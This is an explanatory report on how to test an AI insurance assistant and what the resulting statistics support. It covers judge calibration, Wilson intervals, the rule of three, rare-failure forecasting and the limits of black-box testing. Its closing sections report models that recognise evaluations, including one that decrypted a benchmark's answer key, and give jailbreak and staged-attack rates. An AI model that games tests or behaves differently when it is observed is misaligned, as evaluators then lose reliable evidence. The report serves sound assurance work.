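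Automation can also change what a team measures. The International Network points out that testers drift towards whatever a machine can score easily. A judge can easily check whether an answer states the hire-car limit, but it is harder and more important to score whether a worried policyholder would come away believing she was covered. It is sensible to use rules for the simple facts and a judge for the rest, and to have experts mark a random sample and every answer the judge flags as serious.

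### Checking an automated judge

The International Network advises comparing an automated judge's marks with human marks on a representative sample before relying on the judge. For example, experts might mark 400 answers and find 40 wrong, and the judge would then mark the same answers so that the two sets of marks could be compared.

| | Experts: wrong | Experts: right |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: wrong | 28 | 9 |
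| Judge: right | 12 | 351 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 379 answers out of 400, or almost 95%. That sounds excellent, but a judge that passed every answer would agree 90% of the time. This one missed 12 of the 40 errors, or 30%. A standard statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement (0.9475) and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side marks an answer wrong (0.826). Kappa is about 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The report should also give the miss rate (30%) and the false-alarm rate (9 of 360, or 2.5%), because an analyst needs both to correct the measured error rate for the judge's mistakes.

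If serious errors are rare, a random sample will contain too few to show how often the judge misses them. At a rate of 1%, 400 answers would include about four. Experts can add answers with planted errors to increase the number, though planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

Judges also have known biases, and an overall agreement figure can hide them. IMDA mentions a preference for longer outputs. In insurance, a long answer that lists many conditions looks thorough, but each added sentence may say something the policy does not support. To test for this bias, the tester can add true but irrelevant sentences to some correct answers and see whether their scores rise.

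A judge may also give overly high marks to answers from its own model family. This matters most when a client compares products built on different models, since one product's marks could be inflated. Comparing the judge's marks with human marks separately for each product would reveal the problem. Using a judge from another family, or several judges, also helps.

A vague rubric (the instructions given to the judge), such as "Is this answer accurate and helpful?", leaves the judge to decide what counts as accurate and helpful. A better rubric for the insurance assistant would be: "Mark a serious error if the answer promises cover that the attached clause excludes, or leaves out a condition without which the cover does not apply." The judge needs to be given the clause, or it will rely on general information about insurance.

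A judge can match its human markers perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. Patel's *judge calibration*, a post on a personal blog, explains that if the person who wrote the rubric also labels the sample, that person's agreement with the judge shows only that both follow the rubric. Patel recommends having a second person label the answers independently, and rewriting the rubric if the two people disagree often. If the tester adjusts the judge to fit the labelled answers, the final check needs a fresh set of labelled answers.

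### Making the run usable as evidence

A vendor can run a good test and still have little evidence to show a sceptical client a year later. The client needs to see that nobody changed the success criteria to fit the results and that the scores came from the product on sale. Much of this evidence depends on what the tester records before and during the run.

| Record | What a reader can check with it |
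|---|---|
| The claim, pass mark and scoring rules, dated before the run | Whether anyone changed them to suit the results |
| The release, model version, model host, system prompt, documents, filters and settings | Whether this is the product that the client would buy |
| Every question and raw reply, with the passages the search retrieved | Whether the replies deserve their scores |
| The judge's version, rubric and output for each answer | Whether the judge applied the rubric |
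| Every question left out or run again, with the reason | Whether the exclusions flattered the product |
| Every run on the same questions, including abandoned ones | Whether the vendor reported only its best attempt |

The International Network recommends a demanding version of what scientists call preregistration, in which the testers plan the experiments, draft the report and get both approved before they start work on the model.

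Held-out questions are ones that the people who tune the product have never seen. Suppose a vendor tries twenty versions of its instructions on the same 1,000 questions, and every version has a true error rate of 1%. Each would make about ten errors on average, but if their errors were independent, the best of the twenty would typically make about five by chance. The vendor could then report an error rate of 0.5% without having improved the product. In practice the versions would share many errors, so the effect would be smaller, but it always favours the vendor.

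The International Network suggests, as a rule of thumb, splitting the questions into a handful for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. For a claim about a low failure rate, the final set has to be large enough to support the threshold, whatever its share of the total, and may well need to be the largest of the three.

The people who tune the product should not have access to the final test questions. NIST has applied the same principle to AI developers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that prevents models from being exposed to the test data in advance, starting with models that handle images as well as text. An outside tester could withhold questions in the same way for the insurer, but could use each set only once, because questions sent to an assistant on the vendor's servers end up in the vendor's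 logs. If the vendor repairs the product by studying the questions it failed, those questions belong in the tuning set from then on.

Pinning the version is difficult when the vendor rents its model from a cloud provider. Badagi and colleagues note that the provider can update the model and silently change how every prompt behaves. The International Network adds that different hosts may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, and that replies vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. The tester should therefore record the host and dates as well as the model's name, and ask some questions several times. Repeating a small fixed set of questions at the beginning and end of a long run would give some warning if the product changed in between.

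Excluding missing replies can affect the reported error rate more than the errors found. Suppose the tester asks 1,000 questions, 50 time out, and 8 of the 950 replies contain a serious error. The vendor could report 8 out of 950, or 0.84%. If all 50 missing replies had also contained serious errors, the rate would be 5.8%. They probably would not all have been wrong, but long, complicated questions are more likely both to time out and to produce errors. The test plan should specify in advance whether a timeout is counted as a failure, repeated or excluded.

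A small trial run catches many of these problems early, but the logs should label it as a trial. Somebody should read a sample of the replies, including some that passed, because average scores can hide formatting faults and misread instructions. The replies may also contain signs that the model recognised it was being tested.

### The Singapore Airlines test

The test of Singapore Airlines' search assistant combines many of these choices. The assistant answers travellers' questions on the airline's public website. Like the insurer's assistant, it answers from the company's documents, which it searches by keyword and by meaning. The airline, the testing firm Resaro and IMDA started from five risks and considered the protections already in place, including a layered prompt, which puts instructions before and after each traveller's question. They decided that the main remaining risk was an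 inaccurate or incomplete answer, for example about entry requirements, and tested for that.

Resaro started with questions that the airline's business units had already written for internal tests, along with the right answers and source documents. It expanded these into a set of 2,800 questions. A language model wrote about two thirds of them, and the rest were the airline's questions altered with misspellings and synonyms to imitate real typing. Resaro left out hostile prompts, reasoning that the assistant's safeguards already dealt with them. A client would want separate evidence for that assumption.

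Scoring began with the whole product. A language model split each reply and each reference answer into separate factual statements, and an automated judge compared the two lists. This gave a score for precision (P) and one for completeness, which Resaro calls recall (R). Resaro combined the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In the insurance example, the reference answer might be that the policy pays for a hire car, for up to seven days, if an approved garage does the repair. The assistant replies that the policy pays for a hire car for up to fourteen days. One of its two statements is right, so precision is 1/2. It gives one of the three required facts, so recall is 1/3, and F1 is 0.4.

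Resaro then scored the parts on whether the search found all the necessary documents, whether it also returned irrelevant ones, and whether the reply's statements came from the retrieved documents. In the hire-car case, these scores would show whether "fourteen days" came from the wrong document or from none of the retrieved documents. Resaro ran both stages on original and altered questions. If the search scores fell when travellers misspelt words, the airline would know to work on the search.

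Resaro published this method but no results. The one score in its account, a recall of 0.95, only illustrates what recall means. The account is useful to other testers, but it gives travellers and regulators no evidence of how well the assistant works. It also does not describe any comparison of the judge with human markers. A third of Resaro's questions were variations on questions from the airline's internal tests. The airline had improved the assistant after those tests, so the assistant may do better on those variations than on questions unrelated to the tests.

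In a future test, Resaro would score clarity and relevance, since a correct answer can still be hard to follow. It would also give important statements more weight. Under the current scheme, an answer with the wrong form name can get the same F1 as one with the wrong visa rule. A high average F1 therefore would not support a claim like the insurer's, which is about how many answers contain serious errors.

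The third change is to ask each question several times. An assistant that gets a question wrong in three runs out of ten will pass a single test on that question 70% of the time. Repeated runs give a steadier average and show which questions the assistant regularly gets wrong.

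## What the numbers support

After experts mark a sample of answers, the tester has to work out how far the results apply to unmarked answers. Suppose the tester randomly selected 1,200 of the 40,000 questions that policyholders asked in one month and put them to release 4.2 of the assistant. Claims handlers marked the replies and found 24 material errors (2.0%), meaning grade 2 or above on the severity scale, and no severe errors, meaning grade 3 or 4. The insurer claims that fewer than 1% of answers about cover contain severe errors.

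### The interval around 2.0%

Dobriban (2025) explains in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* that when each answer is marked right or wrong, testing a black-box system means estimating a binomial rate. This is the probability of a right answer, assuming the results are independent, and statisticians have standard methods for estimating it.

If the true error rate is p, the rate in a random sample of n answers varies around p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of samples give a rate within 1.96 standard errors of p. The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, contains every value of p that would put the observed rate p̂ within that distance. Its two ends are the solutions of

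(p̂ − p)² = z² p(1 − p)/n, with z = 1.96.

This is a quadratic equation in p, and solving it gives

p = [p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

With p̂ = 0.02 and n = 1,200, the interval is (0.0216 ± 0.0081)/1.0032, or about 1.35% to 2.96%. At these rates, the assistant would make about 540 to 1,180 material errors in a month of 40,000 questions.

The 95% describes the method. If many testers each drew their own sample and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. To halve the interval's width, the tester would need about 4,800 questions, because the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

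Many reports use a simpler formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which gives 1.21% to 2.79% here. Dobriban's review cites evidence that such intervals can be inaccurate for samples of 100 or fewer. When a test finds no errors, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the product's error rate is certain to be zero.

### No severe errors in 1,200 answers

If the assistant made severe errors at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent answers would be (1 − p)^n. At a true rate of 0.1%, a test of 1,200 answers would come out clean 30% of the time. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

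(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a test of 1,200 answers finds no severe errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the severe error rate is about 3/1,200, or 0.25%, by the rule of three. For a product that gives 40,000 answers a month, that result is compatible with up to about 100 severe errors a month.

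The insurer's claim is narrower because it concerns only questions about cover, which make up a quarter of all questions and about 300 of those in the sample. With no severe errors in 300 answers, the upper limit is 0.99%, just under the 1% threshold. One severe error would have raised the limit to about 1.6%, and the claim would have failed.

Stricter claims need much larger samples.

| Claimed limit | Severe errors a month at that limit | Answers needed with no errors | Answers needed with one error |
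|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 400 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 300,000 | 470,000 |

A tester would need about 300,000 independent cases without an error to support an error rate of "fewer than 1 in 100,000", the kind of rate Pieces Technologies advertised to hospitals. The insurer's assistant receives that many questions in seven and a half months. One claims handler, spending three minutes on each answer, would need 15,000 hours to mark them all.

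A product that meets the limit could still easily fail such a test. If its true rate were half the limit, 300,000 answers would contain 1.5 severe errors on average, and the chance of finding none would be only 22%. A vendor that wants a reasonable chance of passing needs either a larger sample or a product with a true rate far below the limit.

Measuring the rate of a rare event takes more runs than showing that the rate is below a limit. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million requires about ten million runs.

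### Questions that fail together

All these calculations assume that each answer is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose instead that the tester chose 150 of the insurer's documents and asked eight questions about each. If the search component misreads a table in one document, the assistant may get several of those eight questions wrong, and the tester will have found the same fault several times.

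Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 when questions about the same document fail independently and 1 when they always pass or fail together. For groups of m questions, the variance of the error rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 8 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.7, so the 1,200 questions carry as much information as about 706 independent ones (1,200/1.7). The interval for material errors widens to about 1.2% to 3.3%, and the limit for severe errors rises from 0.25% to about 0.42%, or 170 severe errors a month.

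Even a small adjustment means the test no longer supports the claim about cover. If its 300 questions are spread evenly across the documents, two to each, the design effect is only 1.1, but that raises the upper limit from 0.99% to about 1.1%.

The correction can be much larger in practice. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) as finding that standard errors can more than triple once the analyst accounts for repeated answers to the same question. If the standard error triples, 1,200 answers give about as much precision as 133 independent ones.

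Using more documents helps more than asking more questions about each one. With the same total number of questions, asking four on each of 300 documents would give a design effect of 1.3 and an effective sample of 923. The tester can estimate ρ from the material errors, but not from severe ones, because there were none. Severe errors may be more clustered, for example if they mostly come from a few badly drafted exclusions.

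### Correcting for an automated judge

An automated judge could mark 10,000 answers instead of 1,200, but its marks would be less reliable. Suppose it flags 3.0% of the answers as containing a material error. The tester knows from a calibration sample that experts also marked that the judge catches 80% of wrong answers (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of right ones (its specificity).

The flagged answers are a mixture of real errors and false alarms. If the true error rate is p, then

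flagged rate = 0.80p + 0.01(1 − p).

Setting this to 0.03 and solving gives p = (0.03 − 0.01)/0.79, or about 2.5%. That means about 253 of the 10,000 answers are wrong. The judge flags 203 of them and misses 50, and it also flags 97 correct answers. The misses offset only some of the false alarms, so the raw 3.0% is too high.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction and show how to compute its interval. The interval has to include the uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), which come from samples too. With n answers in the test, and m₁ wrong and m₀ right answers in the calibration sample, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

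[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where f is the flagged rate. Suppose the calibration sample had 100 wrong answers and 500 right ones. An interval that ignored calibration would run from 2.1% to 3.0%. The full interval runs from 1.3% to 3.7%, or 1.1% to 3.6% with the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues add. Either is wider than the interval from the handlers' 1,200 marks, despite the much larger sample.

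Most of the interval's extra width comes from uncertainty about the specificity. The calibration sample contained only five false alarms, and if the true false-alarm rate were 2% instead of 1%, the corrected error rate would be about 1.3%. The tester could calibrate on more correct answers, but it would take less work to have experts read all 300 flagged answers, which would take about 15 hours. This would remove the false alarms, leaving only the missed errors to estimate, and narrow the interval to about 2.1% to 3.0%.

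The correction also depends on how good the judge is. The divisor Se + Sp − 1, called Youden's J, is 0.79 here, but it is zero for a judge no better than chance. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested judges on two small models' answers to exam questions. On biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of about 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. At 0.09, any error in the flagged rate or the calibration grows about elevenfold. When Fiedler used one calibration for both models, one comparison gave a confident but wrong result about which model was more accurate.

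Lee and colleagues point out that their correction still works if the product makes more errors in the test than in the calibration sample, provided the judge's own error rates stay the same. Fiedler's results show that those rates can change when the answers come from a different model. PPI++, an alternative, bases its estimate on the experts' marks and uses the judge only to make that estimate more precise. It works better with a weak judge, but needs expert marks on answers from the product under test. An insurer should ask for those marks whichever method the vendor uses.

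### The questions in the test and the questions to come

A vendor can report how the assistant did on these 1,200 questions, or estimate how it would do on similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The best estimate of both may be 98%, but the two estimates have different uncertainty.

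Imagine that the assistant always gives the same reply to the same question, so it would get the same 24 questions wrong every time. Its benchmark accuracy is then exactly 98%, with no uncertainty at all. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain, because another 1,200 questions might include 18 that it gets wrong, or 31. For an average over n questions with K runs of each, the variance of the generalized figure is

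B/n + W/(nK).

B is how much the assistant's chance of failing varies between questions, and W is the average variation between runs of the same question. Only W contributes to the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy. Extra runs reduce the uncertainty from W, but only more questions reduce the uncertainty from B.

Keller and colleagues compared ways of computing these figures on simulated data and on the results of 22 leading language models on three public benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). The usual method takes the average score and estimates its uncertainty by dividing the standard deviation by √n. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, this makes the interval for benchmark accuracy too wide. The interval is valid for generalized accuracy, though more runs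 per question can make it narrower.

On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A vendor could truthfully report that its model beat a rival's on the published questions even if the evidence did not show that it would do better on new ones.

The study also tested generalized linear mixed models, a standard technique in other sciences. These assign an ability to each language model and a difficulty to each question, and treat the questions as a sample from a larger population. The mixed models produced similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals, but they require more assumptions about the data, which the analyst has to check.

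An average score can hide how consistently a model answers. The models scored about 83% both on problems about reading simple tables and on problems about spotting invalid arguments. On the tables, a model tended to get a given question either right or wrong every time, and scores differed more from question to question. On the arguments, results varied more between runs of the same question.

An insurer nearly always needs generalized accuracy, because its policyholders will ask questions that are not among the 1,200 in the test. But generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those sampled, and this sample came from a single month. If a storm brings in thousands of flood claims the next month, the interval does not apply to questions about them.

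### Asking the same question again

Two assistants with a 2% error rate can need different repairs. Suppose one always fails on the same 24 of the 1,200 questions, while the other has a 2% chance of failing on any question. If the tester asks each question five times, each assistant will make about 120 errors in 6,000 replies. The first assistant's errors will fall on 24 questions, while the second's will be scattered over about 115. The vendor can trace the first assistant's errors to particular documents or send those questions to a human. Neither repair works for the second assistant, because its errors aren't tied to particular questions. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) uses this distinction to argue that repeated runs should be a basic requirement of testing.

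Repeated runs add no evidence if an assistant always answers a question the same way. If none of the 6,000 replies contained a severe error, a vendor could easily apply the rule of three to all 6,000 and report a limit of 0.05%, but for such an assistant the limit is still 0.25%.

The researchers behind that comment have built a set of reliability measures for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as issuing refunds as well as answering. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define twelve measures in four groups: consistency between runs, robustness to changes in wording and conditions, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results), and safety, by which they mean how serious the failures are. They score the consistency of outcomes on a task as

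(2p̂ − 1)²,

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed, and average it over all tasks. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so the measure makes sense only alongside the success rate.

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, five times each. Outcomes varied between runs even at temperature zero, and consistency was low for all the models. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with a moderate improvement on customer service and a barely visible one on the general tasks.

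Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with technical faults such as a tool that timed out, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. However, recent models broke the rules of the customer-service tasks much less often than older ones, and their stated confidence was usually closer to their actual success rate. Their most common violation was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a refund.

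The study covers two sets of tasks with one agent design for each, so its results may not carry over to an insurer's assistant. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the original 50 customer-service tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong reference answers. An insurer's answer key can contain errors too. If the key is wrong for 1% of questions, nobody can use it to show an error rate below 1%.

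Consistency matters to an insurer because many policyholders ask the same questions. If the assistant answers a question correctly 90% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance that five policyholders all get the right answer is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Neighbours with the same policy may also discover that they were given different answers.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Running 300,000 test cases is usually impractical, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate how often rare failures occur from smaller samples. Each method makes up for some of the missing data with an assumption or deeper access to the model.

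A question that gets a safe answer today may get a bad one on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a bad answer, p, for every question in the test, either by asking repeatedly or from the probabilities that the model assigns to words. They convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict rare floods, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line and extend it to estimate p for the most dangerous question in a much larger set.

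In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the method used 900 questions to predict the highest failure probability among 90,000, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether to investigate further, but too rough to support a contractual limit.

The method assumes that future questions come from the same population as the test questions. That assumption fails if users change their behaviour or attackers adapt. The method is also sensitive to chance because its results depend on ten scores. The team extrapolated by at most a factor of about a thousand, because they needed real results to check their predictions against.

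Importance sampling makes the failure common and then corrects for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal signals so that it misbehaves more often. They sample answers from the altered model and multiply each failure by

(probability of the answer in the original model) / (probability in the altered model).

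For example, if the altered model gives a bad answer one time in ten, and the original is a thousand times less likely to give each of those answers, the original's estimated rate of bad answers is 1 in 10,000. The team estimated probabilities of that size from 500 samples, and overall needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition would.

Testing each request once can miss most of the requests that a model will answer harmfully if asked repeatedly. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, answered 313 harmful requests once each, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. Rewording had an even larger effect. For one offensive request, an innocent paraphrase raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4, another small model, from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An estimate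 for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond to the same request worded differently.

Several newer methods make similar savings. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) compares a model's word probabilities before and after safety training, and uses the difference to make failures more common. With about 1,000 labelled answers, plus an unlabelled scan that takes little compute, it estimated rates down to about 1 in 100,000 for versions of a small open model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged. It tracks the model's internal state during writing and samples more from partial answers that seem to be heading for a failure.

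The insurer cannot use these methods from outside, because they need the model's weights, word probabilities or internal state. Its vendor may not be able to use them either, because it rents the model. The model developer has access, but its estimate would apply to the model, not the product.

Kim and colleagues' approach is more promising for an outside tester because it changes the questions instead of the model. They wrote templates for school mathematics problems, generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers, and found that failures clustered on a few values. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Their method finds such values in a first round of tests, samples them more heavily, and then reweights the results to correct for the oversampling, much as the insurer did with its flood questions. In the best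 case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling.

An insurer could build similar templates from policy types, cover limits and kinds of damage. But the method needs questions that a program can generate and mark, and an early round that finds at least some failures. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template that produced too few failures. They also took several answers to each question and counted a failure only when most were wrong, which removes random slips. The savings shrank when they took fewer answers per question, and a policyholder gets only one.

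Whatever the method, someone has to decide which mistakes in the estimate matter most. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that an underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate wastes auditors' time. Underestimates are usually worse for an insurer that wants to limit severe errors, so the insurer should check how often a method's past forecasts were too low. In the main test by Jones and colleagues, forecasts were too low 34% of the time.

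### Why an attack success rate is not a frequency

An attack success rate depends on which techniques the testers chose to try. Suppose they try ten techniques on each of 100 forbidden requests. One technique works every time and the others never do, so 100 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, a rate of 10%. If the testers add ten more techniques that never work, the rate falls to 5%, although the product is as easy to attack as before. A Wilson interval around the rate would describe the uncertainty only for more attempts of the same mix, because the testers didn't draw the prompts at random from real use.

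To turn the rate into a frequency, the insurer would need to know how often people attack the assistant and how well their methods work. If 20 of the 40,000 monthly questions were attacks and 5% succeeded, there would be one successful attack a month. If someone wrote a script that sent 10,000 attacks in an evening, 500 could succeed.

The rate can also overstate the danger in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues note that a search for the worst prompt may find failures too rare to come up in practice. The search can also miss common failures if it covers the wrong prompts.

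When an attack has several steps, the risk limit supported by a record with no successes depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI agent that fails all ten test attempts at each stage of a dangerous four-stage task. This record supports a completion risk of at most 1%, at 97.5% confidence, over 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but over only 10 attempts if it keeps its progress.

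Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at any stage in real use than in the test, an assumption the test results cannot confirm. A similar calculation would apply to an attacker trying to extract a customer's file from the insurer's assistant in stages. The attack would be harder if the assistant cleared the conversation after each refusal than if it let the attacker continue from the last successful step.

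## What testing from outside cannot establish

A confidence interval covers only sampling error. Anyone who relies on it as assurance evidence also assumes that the test questions resemble the real ones, that the scores measure the failure the client cares about, and that the product behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. A tester who can only send questions and read answers has limited ways to check these assumptions, and a larger sample does not help.

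### What black-box tests do establish

One bad answer proves that a failure exists. If release 4.2 of the insurance assistant promises a hire car that the policy excludes, the tester doesn't need to see inside the product to know that it can make this mistake. The tester can also use a random sample of real questions to estimate how often the mistake happens on similar questions.

Comparisons between versions work well too, because many weaknesses of a test affect both versions alike. Suppose the tester gives releases 4.2 and 4.3 the same 1,200 questions, and 4.3 corrects 15 of 4.2's errors but makes 3 new ones. If the two releases were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

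Black-box testing reliably shows how a system behaves in practice only when the test conditions match the conditions of use, and they often don't. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, partly because the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee depends on the same match in conditions, though test results still have an advantage over documents, which may describe the product wrongly.

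Black-box tests cannot prove that a failure is absent. A ten-word question drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words has 10³⁰ possible forms. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber any test set. For the same reason, red teaming shows only the worst behaviour the testers managed to provoke, and the product may be capable of worse.

Testing from outside also cannot establish what caused an error. If the assistant promises a hire car for fourteen days when the policy allows seven, the tester sees the same words whether the search or the model was at fault. Asking the assistant to explain its answer doesn't settle which it was, because the reasons that language models give for their answers tend not to match how they reached them (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*).

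### Questions and settings that differ from real use

A test result applies to other conditions only by assumption, and the first thing that can differ is the mix of questions. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for predefined, known risks. They also propose adjusting each failure rate for how often people make that kind of request:

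estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

In one example, Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful ones, roughly a twofold difference. But in a public collection of real chats, self-harm accounted for 5 requests in 10,000 and hateful content for 14. The model would therefore fail on an estimated 1 in 100,000 real requests because of self-harm content and 7 in 100,000 because of hateful content, about a sixfold difference. These estimates assume that real requests are as easy to refuse as the test ones, which nobody has shown.

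The test setting can differ as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company tested how the model behaves as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production. That is a sensible way to study the model, but the results describe a configuration customers don't use.

Product tests have the same problem on a smaller scale. A tester's account with the insurer might hold only a car policy. However many questions the tester asks from that account, they would not reveal that the assistant confuses policy documents when a customer has a car, a house and a boat insured.

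### Scores that measure something else

A test has construct validity if it measures the property its makers say it measures. Repeatable scores are not enough to establish this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that a benchmark can reproduce a score while systematically missing part of what it should cover.

Weak validity seems common. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences.

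| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Used a contested definition (among those that gave one) | 47.8% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Used convenience sampling | 27.0% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Convenience sampling means using whatever questions are at hand. The review gives the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how well it handles large numbers.

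These percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately (a mean score of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They describe academic benchmarks up to 2024, so vendors' private tests may be better or worse.

The scoring method alone can greatly change a result. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) ran the prompts from five benchmarks on 13 open models and scored the replies with all five benchmarks' scoring methods. The benchmarks all draw their lists of harms from the usage policies of large AI providers. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own scorer marked 97% of the replies unsafe, while the other four marked about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same replies unsafe.

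The scorers used different definitions of "unsafe". The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer, which gave the 12%, requires specific harmful details. The clearly safe and clearly unsafe models mostly kept their ranks whichever method was used, but a model adapted for finance ranged over nine of the thirteen ranks. The three models whose ranks varied most were all adapted for a particular field, as many vendors' models are.

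According to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), benchmark scores shape procurement guidelines even though researchers rarely audit what the benchmarks measure. A client that asks for "at least 95% safe responses" without naming the scorer has not really set a standard.

### Test questions in the training data

Suppose 30% of the insurer's test questions have leaked into the model's training data and the assistant now gets all the leaked questions right. If it gets 2% of other questions wrong, the test will show an error rate of only 1.4%.

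Published questions are the most likely to have appeared in a model's training data, and benchmark designers often reuse them. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams.

Outsiders may never learn that a model was trained on the questions used to test it. In November 2025 Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, which had stated that the company trained only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. It had also trained on the public test questions. Anthropic replaced a chart of scores on those questions with scores from a semi-private set that it had not used in training. A client who tested the model on the public questions could have got an inflated score and would not have found the reason in the answers.

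A model that can search the web may also find the answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a benchmark of hard-to-find facts and decrypted its answer key.

The insurer's test questions are less likely than most to have leaked into the assistant's training data, because they come from its customers and are private. A tester can also check for leakage by writing new questions and comparing the results with those on the old ones. If the assistant does much better on the old questions, leakage is a likely explanation, though the old questions may just be easier.

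### Models that recognise a test

Many language models can tell a test from real use. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of conversations and agent tasks from evaluations from 333 records from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. Because the models were asked directly, these results do not show how often a model thinks about being tested unprompted, or whether it then acts differently.

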